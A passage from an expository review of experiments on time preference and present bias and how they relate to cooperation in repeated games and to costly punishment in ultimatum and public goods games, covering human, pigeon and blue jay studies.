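This calculation assumes that $10 is worth exactly 1.25 times as much to someone as $8. If the value of money rises with its square root instead, the same answers give a δ of 0.95 and a β of 0.94. Ignoring this curvature makes people look more impatient and more present-biased than they are. Cheung (2024), in *Time preference*, lists whether and how to correct for it among the decisions researchers must make, and concludes that no method of measuring time preference is currently a gold standard. Published estimates of annual discount rates range from zero to thousands of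 per cent, so they depend heavily on the method.

Choices about money can also hide present bias. The bias concerns when people enjoy a benefit or bear a cost, and they rarely spend money the moment they receive it. Someone with savings who gets $10 today instead of next week doesn't have to consume anything sooner, so they may take whichever option pays more interest, even if they always put off unpleasant work. These choices can also overstate the bias, since a person may take the immediate money because they have bills to pay this week or doubt that the experimenter will pay later. In many real partnerships, cooperating takes effort rather than money, so a β estimated from choices about money may be a poor guide to how strongly a partner is tempted to shirk.

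### Changing when the payoffs arrive

Most experiments on "infinite" games vary the probability of another round. In Dal Bó's early experiments, people cooperated more when that probability was higher. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from many later experiments. Cooperation was more likely when it could be an equilibrium, but it became common only when it was worthwhile even for players who were quite unsure what their partner would do. These results show that people respond to how long the game is likely to last, but they don't test whether personal impatience matters, because everyone in a session faces the same probability and usually receives all the money at the end.

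Kim (2017), in *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, reports detailed results from an early version of the experiment with weekly and monthly payments. In it, 226 students at Brown University each played 20 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each game and a 75 per cent chance that each round would be followed by another. Mutual cooperation paid each player $4 and mutual defection $2, while a lone defector got $5 and a lone cooperator $1.

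Kim chose one game at random and paid for its rounds on different dates. One group received the first round's payoff that day and the rest weekly. A second group also received its first payoff that day but the rest monthly. A third group received monthly payments starting a month later, so that β would reduce all of its payoffs equally. Every payment came through the same phone app, so later ones were no harder to collect. The table shows how many students cooperated in the first round of a game.

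| Payment schedule | First game | Last game | All 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, starting today | 74% | 68% | 71% |
| Weekly, starting today | 67% | 84% | 83% |
| Monthly, starting in a month | 79% | 90% | 83% |

The groups did not differ significantly in the first game. By the last game, first-round cooperation was 16 percentage points higher with weekly payments than with monthly payments starting that day, and 22 points higher with the initial delay. Across all rounds, cooperation was 63 per cent with monthly payments starting that day, 72 per cent with weekly payments and 77 per cent with the delay. The 63 per cent rate differed significantly from the rate with the delay, but not from the rate with weekly payments.

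This is the best available evidence that discounting affects cooperation between people, because Kim chose the payment schedule, which makes personal traits an unlikely explanation for the differences. The main statistical weakness is that each schedule had only four sessions. Students in a session play each other and influence each other's habits, so there were far fewer independent observations than students.

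The effects are also much larger than the students' measured discounting would predict. Kim measured β and δ separately before the games. The average β was 0.98 and the average δ 0.90 for a delay of a week, compared with 1.01 and 0.87 for a month. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, the average student had a future weight W of about 2.0 with weekly payments and 1.9 with monthly ones. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game if W is at least 0.5. Uncertainty about the partner hardly changes this. A student who thinks the partner will either play grim trigger or always defect should cooperate if grim trigger seems at least 25 per cent likely with weekly payments, or 26 per cent with monthly ones.

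The effect of the initial delay is even harder to explain, because the average student had no present bias for it to remove. About 30 per cent had a monthly β below 1, but 25 per cent had one above 1, and for them the delay should have made cooperation less attractive. The money questions may have missed a bias that affected play. Kim raises another possibility, that the schedule changed what students expected of each other. A student may think that a partner who gets nothing today is less tempted to defect, and cooperate for that reason. Present bias would then still matter, but through students' beliefs about their partners.

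### Do patient individuals cooperate more?

Harris and Madden (2002) and Yi, Johnson and Bickel (2005) reported that students who discounted delayed money more steeply defected more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *The Relationship Between Temporal Discounting and the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2007) repeated the test with 31 people who were abusing prescription opioids and about to enter a treatment study. They made choices about hypothetical rewards of two sizes and played 60 rounds. Those who discounted more steeply again defected more. With only 31 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could detect only fairly strong relationships, and studies this small tend to overstate the ones they find.

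In *Patience is a virtue*, Curry, Price and Price (2008) found that people with lower discount rates contributed more in a public goods game. The researchers suggest that patient people are better suited to exchanging favours.

This explanation fits poorly with games that last less than an hour. Waiting one more minute reduces the weight on a payoff by only about a thousandth of one per cent for a person with a k of 0.013 per day, a typical value in the questionnaire used earlier for language models. Patient and impatient people therefore have almost the same W in such a game. Kim makes a related point about experiments that pay for all rounds at the end, where no delay separates the payoffs. Any correlation between patience and cooperation in these games needs another explanation. One possibility is that people who choose money now also tend to act on whatever is immediate, so they overlook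 the next round even when it is seconds away.

Davis, Ivanov and Korenok found much weaker relationships when they measured many traits at once. In *Individual characteristics and behavior in repeated games* (2015), 92 students played 13 repeated price-setting games and 13 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 93 per cent chance of another round after each one. A week later, 87 of them returned for tests of patience, risk attitude, trust, altruism and reasoning. In the patience test, students chose ten times between $18 that day and a slightly larger sum in a week, and their score was the number of times they chose to wait.

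Davis and colleagues conclude that patience "possibly" affects both individual behaviour and how often a pair cooperates, but call the total number of systematic relationships "surprisingly small". Their patience test does not separate β from δ, because every choice included an option to receive money that day. Errors in measuring patience would probably also weaken its correlation with cooperation. The result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of present bias, especially since the students did not wait between rounds for their payoffs.

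Kim's laboratory experiment did have real delays, but the students' measured β and δ still predicted little about their cooperation. Across the three schedules, Kim tested 18 relationships between β or δ and first-round cooperation. Two were significant at the 5 per cent level, and about one would be expected by chance. A higher δ went with more cooperation in the last game under weekly payments. A higher β went with more cooperation only when the first payment came a month later, the one schedule in which β should make no difference.

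Part of the reason may be that β is hard to measure. The correlation between the students' weekly and monthly values was 0.77 for δ but only 0.24 for β. If a person's measured β changes this much between two sets of questions in one session, it can't predict cooperation well, even if their true β matters a lot. Also, almost all the students were patient enough to cooperate under grim trigger, so differences in δ could affect only which equilibrium they chose.

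### Fishers who share a fishing ground

Fehr and Leibbrandt tested the idea outside the laboratory, among fishers who depended on open-access fishing grounds for most of their income. A fisher who takes too much reduces other people's catch and everyone's future catch, including their own. *Cooperativeness and impatience in the tragedy of the commons*, the 2008 version of the study, reports that fishers who were more patient in an experiment exploited the grounds less, as did those who contributed more in a public goods experiment.

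Patience did not predict contributions in the public goods experiment itself. The 2008 version of the paper had predicted this result, because contributions in the experiment did not affect later payoffs. The published version, *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011), describes cooperativeness and impatience as distinct traits that both affect conservation.

The study is good evidence that patience measured with money can predict how people use a shared resource. It is weaker evidence about cooperation between partners, because an impatient person would also overfish a private lake. Poverty could also explain part of the relationship, since a fisher who needs money this week has a reason both to take the earlier payment and to catch more fish.

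### A repeated game with one round a week

Kim also ran an online experiment with real delays between rounds, the second study in *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics*. In it, 1,355 people in the United States took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They played one round of a prisoner's dilemma each week and received that round's payoff the same week. After each round, the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing.

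In week 0, before the game began, participants chose between $0.50 that week and up to $0.68 a week later. They made the same choice for weeks 3 and 4. The average weekly δ was 0.91 and the average β was 0.995. About 71 per cent had a β of exactly 1, 16 per cent were biased towards the present and 13 per cent towards the future.

People with a higher β cooperated more, while δ had no significant relationship with cooperation. Lowering β by 0.2 was associated with about 7 percentage points less cooperation in week 1, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and 9 points less across all weeks. This experiment and the laboratory one are the only studies discussed here that measure β and δ separately and compare both with cooperation.

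Grim trigger theory does not explain the correlation with β. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 2 cents, and permanent defection then cost 23 cents a week, so a W of about 0.09 was enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Even the least patient person the price list could identify had a W of at least 1.2. Present bias could still have mattered for people who doubted their partner would cooperate. Dropouts also complicate the result for later weeks, because people with a lower β or δ were more likely to leave the experiment early, even though they lost a $3 bonus by doing so.

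In week 3, Kim asked participants again about the choice between weeks 3 and 4, using a design that Halevy published in 2015. Halevy had found that earlier experiments lacked this repeated question. The answers can be used to look for the updating and resetting players described earlier.

| How a person's answers compare | Share of people | Share who were also present-biased in week 0 |
|---|---|---|
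| Same answer all three times | 46% | none |
| Answered differently about the present and the future, then kept to the plan (updating) | 9% | 5% |
| Answered differently about the present and the future, then went back to the answer about the present (resetting) | 6% | 3% |
| Same answer both times in week 0, different in week 3 | 25% | none |
| Three different answers | 14% | 8% |

Few people fit the resetting pattern that the standard model of present bias predicts. Many more changed their answers in other ways. Some may have needed money more in week 3 than they had expected, and others may have answered carelessly.

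In one session, Kim also asked people in week 1 what they would do in week 2 after each possible outcome. Almost everyone whose first round ended in mutual cooperation had planned to cooperate again. About 22 per cent of those with time-inconsistent answers then departed from their plan, compared with 4 per cent of those with time-consistent answers.

A present-biased player who plans to cooperate and then gives in to temptation would behave like this. But 45 per cent of participants gave inconsistent answers about weeks 3 and 4, and only about a quarter of those people had been present-biased in week 0. Careless people would also tend to change their answers and forget their plans. The result shows that some people are less consistent than others across two kinds of decision, but not that present bias is the reason.

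### Intelligence, beliefs and altruism

A correlation between patience and cooperation may be due to intelligence, since people who do well on intelligence tests also tend to discount less. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* compares groups that differ in intelligence but are otherwise very similar, and finds that intelligence has a large positive effect on long-run cooperation. Even patient people may need to reason about later rounds to see why defecting is a mistake. In *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014) study the average cognitive ability and patience of each pair. Looking at pairs makes sense because one partner can end cooperation for both.

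Expectations about the partner probably matter more than small differences in patience. The online appendix to Kim's published article divides students into six groups by payment schedule and by whether they cooperated at the start. In five of the six groups, students whose earlier partners had cooperated more often were significantly more likely to open the last ten games with cooperation. Measured δ had no significant effect in any group. When experimenters delay only the benefits of cooperating in a social dilemma, people cooperate less, partly because they expect others to cooperate less.

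Altruism is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. A generous person may cooperate even in a game with no future rounds. However, Kim cites work by Dreber and colleagues, who found no relationship between how much people gave away in a separate task and how much they cooperated in repeated games where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

Having people play against a computer whose strategy they know removes altruism and uncertainty about the partner as explanations for their choices. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people knew that the computer they played against used grim trigger, but only 1 to 3 per cent always made the choices that theory predicts, and only 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time. Much of the variation in cooperation therefore seems to come from mistakes or habits, which would make any effect of discounting harder to detect.

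A clearer test would combine this kind of opponent with Kim's payment schedules and use payoffs that make cooperation depend on patience. If a lone defector in Kim's laboratory game got $8 instead of $5, a player would need a W of at least 2 to cooperate with grim trigger. That is close to the students' average, so students with a lower W should defect and those with a higher W should cooperate.

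### Pigeons and blue jays

Animals discount rewards steeply over seconds, so the delay between rounds can affect them even in a short session. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Pigeon*, Green, Price and Hamburger had pigeons play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer by pecking coloured keys. The birds generally defected, both when the computer chose at random and when it played tit-for-tat. Defecting is the best choice against a random opponent, but against tit-for-tat it loses food in later rounds, so the pigeons seem to have responded mainly to the immediate reward.

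*Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stephens, McLinn and Stevens, 2002) tested whether captive blue jays would cooperate if immediate rewards mattered less. In some treatments, the birds could eat after every round. In others, the food accumulated in view for several rounds before they could reach it. The opponent either reciprocated or always defected. Cooperation stayed high when the food accumulated and the opponent reciprocated, but declined in every other combination.

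Accumulation works by making the gain from defecting and the later loss arrive together. In the running prisoner's dilemma, a player with a β of 0.5 defects against tit-for-tat because it gains 2 points now and loses 3 only in the next round. If it receives the points from both rounds at the same time, it compares 2 with 3 and cooperates, whatever its discount curve. (The temptation remains in the last round before each release, because the loss then falls in the next batch.)

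The jays' behaviour is direct evidence that discounting can prevent cooperation, and that reducing its effect isn't enough if the partner doesn't reciprocate. It can't show whether the cause is present bias or ordinary impatience, because giving the rewards for several rounds together removes the effect of both β and δ.

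## Do impatient people punish defectors less?

People punish for at least two reasons, and impatience should affect them differently. Punishment can be an investment, in which the punisher gives something up now so that others will cooperate later. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, argues that much of the experimental evidence comes from situations where punishers can expect to end up better off. Punishment can also be retaliation, which people find satisfying in itself. According to the review *Neural components of altruistic punishment*, people who were willing to give up more money to punish showed stronger activity in the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in reward. (Figures without a named source in this section are original calculations.)

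An impatient person should punish less when the benefit comes later, just as a present-biased player may refuse a costly punishment it had planned. The effect of impatience on revenge, which is satisfying immediately, depends on when the punisher pays. Suppose revenge costs someone €2 and feels as good as receiving €1.50 immediately. If they pay on the spot, they hold back however impatient they are, because €1.50 is less than €2. If they pay later, a person with a β of 0.5 counts the cost as only €1 and takes revenge, while an unbiased person still holds back.

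| Reason to punish | Benefit arrives | Cost arrives | Effect of present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in later cooperation | Later | Now | Less punishment |
| Satisfaction from retaliating | Now | Now | None |
| Satisfaction from retaliating | Now | Later | More punishment |

### Impatience and unfair offers

Most of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything, so rejecting a low offer punishes the proposer at the responder's own expense.

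Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Impulsive Choice and Altruistic Punishment Are Correlated*, had 22 volunteers respond to 48 offers in each of two sessions. They believed every offer came from a different person, but the proposers did not exist. The volunteers also made 27 hypothetical choices between money today and more money one week to six months later. Those who discounted more steeply rejected more of the unfair offers, which would have given them about a fifth of the money. The correlation was 0.48, but with so few people, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.08 and 0.75. The study found no significant correlation for fairer offers.

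Before one of the sessions, the volunteers took a drink that lowers serotonin in the brain by limiting the supply of the amino acid tryptophan. The more the drink reduced a volunteer's tryptophan, the more their choices shifted towards immediate money. Volunteers with larger shifts also tended to increase their rejections of unfair offers more, with a correlation of 0.49.

Crockett and colleagues suggest that rejecting an offer is satisfying immediately, whereas the money from accepting it comes only at the end of the experiment. This is the third case in the table. They also cite an experiment by Bolton and Zwick in which responders almost never rejected offers when the proposer would get paid anyway, so the satisfaction seems to come from hurting the proposer.

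As in short repeated games, the difficulty is that typical discount rates barely reduce the value of money over a wait within one laboratory session. The explanation therefore works only if people also apply a separate discount to everything that isn't immediate, as in the β–δ model, and do so even for waits within a session.

Lowering serotonin may change how satisfying retaliation is, as well as how people weigh delays. In a later brain-imaging study, *Serotonin Modulates Striatal Responses to Fairness and Retaliation in Humans*, Crockett, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues (2013) found that lowering serotonin altered punishment by changing how the striatum, which includes the caudate nucleus, responded to fairness and retaliation. In *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity*, Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt (2021) tested the same treatment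 against a placebo in the Hawk-Dove game, where both players do worst if both are aggressive. The treatment made people more inclined to answer expected aggression with aggression. This supports the link between serotonin and retaliation, but it doesn't show that discounting explains the link.

A much larger study confirms that impatient people reject more low offers, though the effect is small. Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2015), in *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, tested 713 residents of Granada, Spain. Each person made an offer as proposer and stated the lowest offer they would accept as responder. The average offer was 46 per cent of the money, and the lowest offer they would accept averaged 35 per cent. The table compares the most impatient people with the most patient.

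| | Difference, as a share of the money | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest offer they accept | 5.8 points higher | 0.017 |
| Offer they make | 4.4 points lower | 0.038 |
| Their own expected payoff | 0.7 points lower | 0.404 |
| Their partner's expected payoff | 3.7 points lower | 0.006 |

Impatient people rejected low offers but tended not to make fair offers themselves, so concern for fairness doesn't explain the rejections well. Espín and colleagues conclude that the motive is spite, a wish to leave the other player with less. Poor strategic thinking is a less likely explanation, because the impatient players' payoffs were not significantly lower.

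The study also weakens the case for present bias as the cause. Espín and colleagues measured impatience over one day and over six months, and the two measures predicted rejections about equally well, even though present bias should not affect choices over the longer delay. The participants also set their limits before seeing an offer, so sudden anger can't explain the result.

### Two kinds of punisher

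*Patient and impatient punishers of free-riders* (Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues, 2012) used a public goods game to test whether the people who punish free-riders are cooperators themselves, which the ultimatum game doesn't show. Espín Martín's thesis, *Illustrations on Cooperative, Competitive and Temporal Choices* (2012), reprints the study and describes its design in detail.

In the experiment, 160 people from small towns in the province of Granada played once in anonymous groups of four. Each received €10 and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. After seeing the contributions, each person could spend up to €3 on punishment, and each euro spent took €3 from another member. Sixty people punished at least once, spending €124 in total.

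To measure impatience, the experimenters offered €150 in one month or a larger sum in seven months. Both payments were delayed, so the answers measure only long-run impatience.

Impatience had no significant overall effect on whether people punished, but its effect depended on how much they had contributed. The table gives the statistical model's predicted probability of punishing at the extremes of the sample.

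| | Contributed €8 less than the others' average | Contributed €6.67 more than the others' average |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | 1% | 81% |
| Most impatient | 49% | 20% |

Few people were this extreme, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is statistically significant. Patient people punished more if they had cooperated, while impatient people punished more if they had not cooperated. Both kinds of punisher mainly targeted low contributors.

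Espín Martín attributes the punishment by impatient free-riders to competition, since paying €1 to take €3 from someone puts the punisher further ahead of that person, or less far behind. He cites Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, who found that free-riders stop punishing when it can't improve their relative position, whereas cooperators punish almost regardless of the cost. In another chapter of the thesis, he reports a similar split in the ultimatum game. The people who reject unfair offers are mainly those who, when they can divide money as they like, either give away exactly half or keep it all.

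The patient cooperators seem to fit the view of punishment as an investment, but each group played only once, so punishing could not bring them any later benefit. Patient people may learn to punish free-riders in lasting relationships, where it benefits them, and keep the habit in a one-shot game. The participants also came from towns of 1,000 to 7,000 people and played alongside their neighbours, so some may have found it hard to treat the game as a single encounter.

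### What happens when people have to wait

If punishment comes from an immediate emotional reaction, a pause before responding might reduce it. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, tested this with 168 students in Maastricht, who played the ultimatum game once for €10. All of them filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. One group of responders filled it in after answering the offer, and the other group between seeing the offer and answering it.

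| Offer | Accepted without a delay | Accepted after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 0% | 66% |
| €2 | 16% | 75% |

Both differences are statistically significant, but each group had only 42 responders across all offer sizes, so the percentages for low offers come from few decisions.

The most obvious explanation is that anger fades, but the questionnaire also changed how long responders waited for payment after deciding. Those who answered at once had to wait another ten minutes for the experiment to end, while those who answered later were nearly finished. If people discount money that is minutes away, the delayed group had a stronger reason to accept. Present bias alone would not produce the effect if both groups waited equally long for payment, because a responder who still wants revenge after ten minutes can still enjoy it immediately. Keeping that wait constant would therefore separate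 the two explanations.

An earlier and much larger experiment found a weaker effect. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, recruited 1,250 people to play online. Proposers could split €10 equally or keep €8 and offer €2. Responders answered immediately, then got an unexpected chance to change their answer 24 hours later. Some people played for cash and others for lottery tickets with the same expected value and a small chance of winning €500.

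| Payment | Responders offered the 8:2 split | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 94 | 43% | 39% |
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 28% | 21% |

In the cash group, nine people switched from rejecting to accepting and six switched the other way, which is no clear change. In the lottery group, eleven switched to accepting and three to rejecting. Oechssler and colleagues report this as significant, with a P-value of 0.029, but they used a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall in rejections. A two-sided test gives about 0.057.

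Several differences could explain why waiting had a large effect in Maastricht but little effect in the online cash game. The online responders had already committed to an answer, and Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to reverse a decision. They also received their money by post, so payment was still not close after a day's wait, whereas in Maastricht responders who waited were about to be paid. The evidence that a pause reduces punishment is therefore mixed, and the Maastricht study, which found the strong effect, was the smaller of the two.

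Oechssler and colleagues also gave participants a short test of whether they resist intuitive but wrong answers, a tendency that earlier research had linked to patience. Impulsive responders were more than twice as likely to reject the unfair offer at first when playing for cash as when playing for lottery tickets, while reflective responders rejected it equally often in both cases. This suggests that impulsiveness does not make people punish more regardless of how they are paid.

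### Testing the investment motive

All these ultimatum and public goods experiments are one-shot, so they can't test whether people punish as an investment in later cooperation. In these games, a person who cared only about their own money would never reject an offer or fine a free-rider, however patient they were.

Future gains don't appear to be the only reason people punish in repeated games. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes a repeated public goods experiment in which one version withheld feedback until the last round. People punished about as much in that version as in the ordinary one. If they had punished mainly to change others' behavior in later rounds, withholding feedback should have reduced punishment.

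*Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games* (Dewey, Ando and colleagues, 2024) reports how quickly people punish. In the first experiment, 719 people played 15 rounds in changing networks. In each round, a player could help all their neighbours (cooperate), do nothing (defect), or give up points to make all their neighbours lose points (punish). Of 9,776 decisions, 562 were punishments. Punishing took 7.0 seconds on average, compared with 5.3 for cooperating and 5.8 for defecting, so punishment in general does not look like a snap reaction.

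Punishments that followed a punishment by a neighbour were the fastest, at 5.5 seconds. Some of these may have been retaliation and others may have been imitation, but we can't tell which from this design. In a second experiment, time pressure did not change the rate of punishment. By contrast, time pressure led to more rejections in an ultimatum experiment that Crockett and colleagues cite. In the network game, players could not punish a defector without also hurting any cooperators around them, which may have made them hesitate.

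None of these experiments measures both β and δ and then observes costly punishment in a repeated game. An experiment could separate the motives by adding a punishment stage to Kim's repeated prisoner's dilemma, charging punishers immediately, and varying whether later rounds pay out weekly or monthly. Slower payments would make later cooperation less valuable, so investors should punish less. Retaliators should punish as much as before, because the timing of their satisfaction and its cost would not change.

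### Can anger make a threat believable?

An immediate emotional reward can lead people to punish even when they care little about the future. The player with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.75 refused to give up 4 points to restore cooperation because it valued the later gain at only 3. If punishing also gave it satisfaction worth slightly more than 1 point, it would carry out the threat. Present-biased people may therefore punish in situations where the theory predicts they won't, and a partner who expects them to get angry has a reason not to defect.

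But this kind of threat may depend on a quick response. Given the acceptance rates that Grimm and Mengel observed, a proposer earned the most on average by offering €5 when the responder answered immediately, but only €1 when the responder had to wait ten minutes. A partner who can delay the response, or who defects when the other player can't react until later, may face a much lower risk of punishment.

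The β–δ models of repeated games include no such reward, and an artificial agent has one only if its training supplied it. A designer could add a bonus for punishing defectors. In the same example, a bonus of slightly more than 1 point would be enough to make the agent punish, but only when it expected to gain from later cooperation. With a bonus above 4 points, it would punish even in the last round, as many people do in one-shot games.
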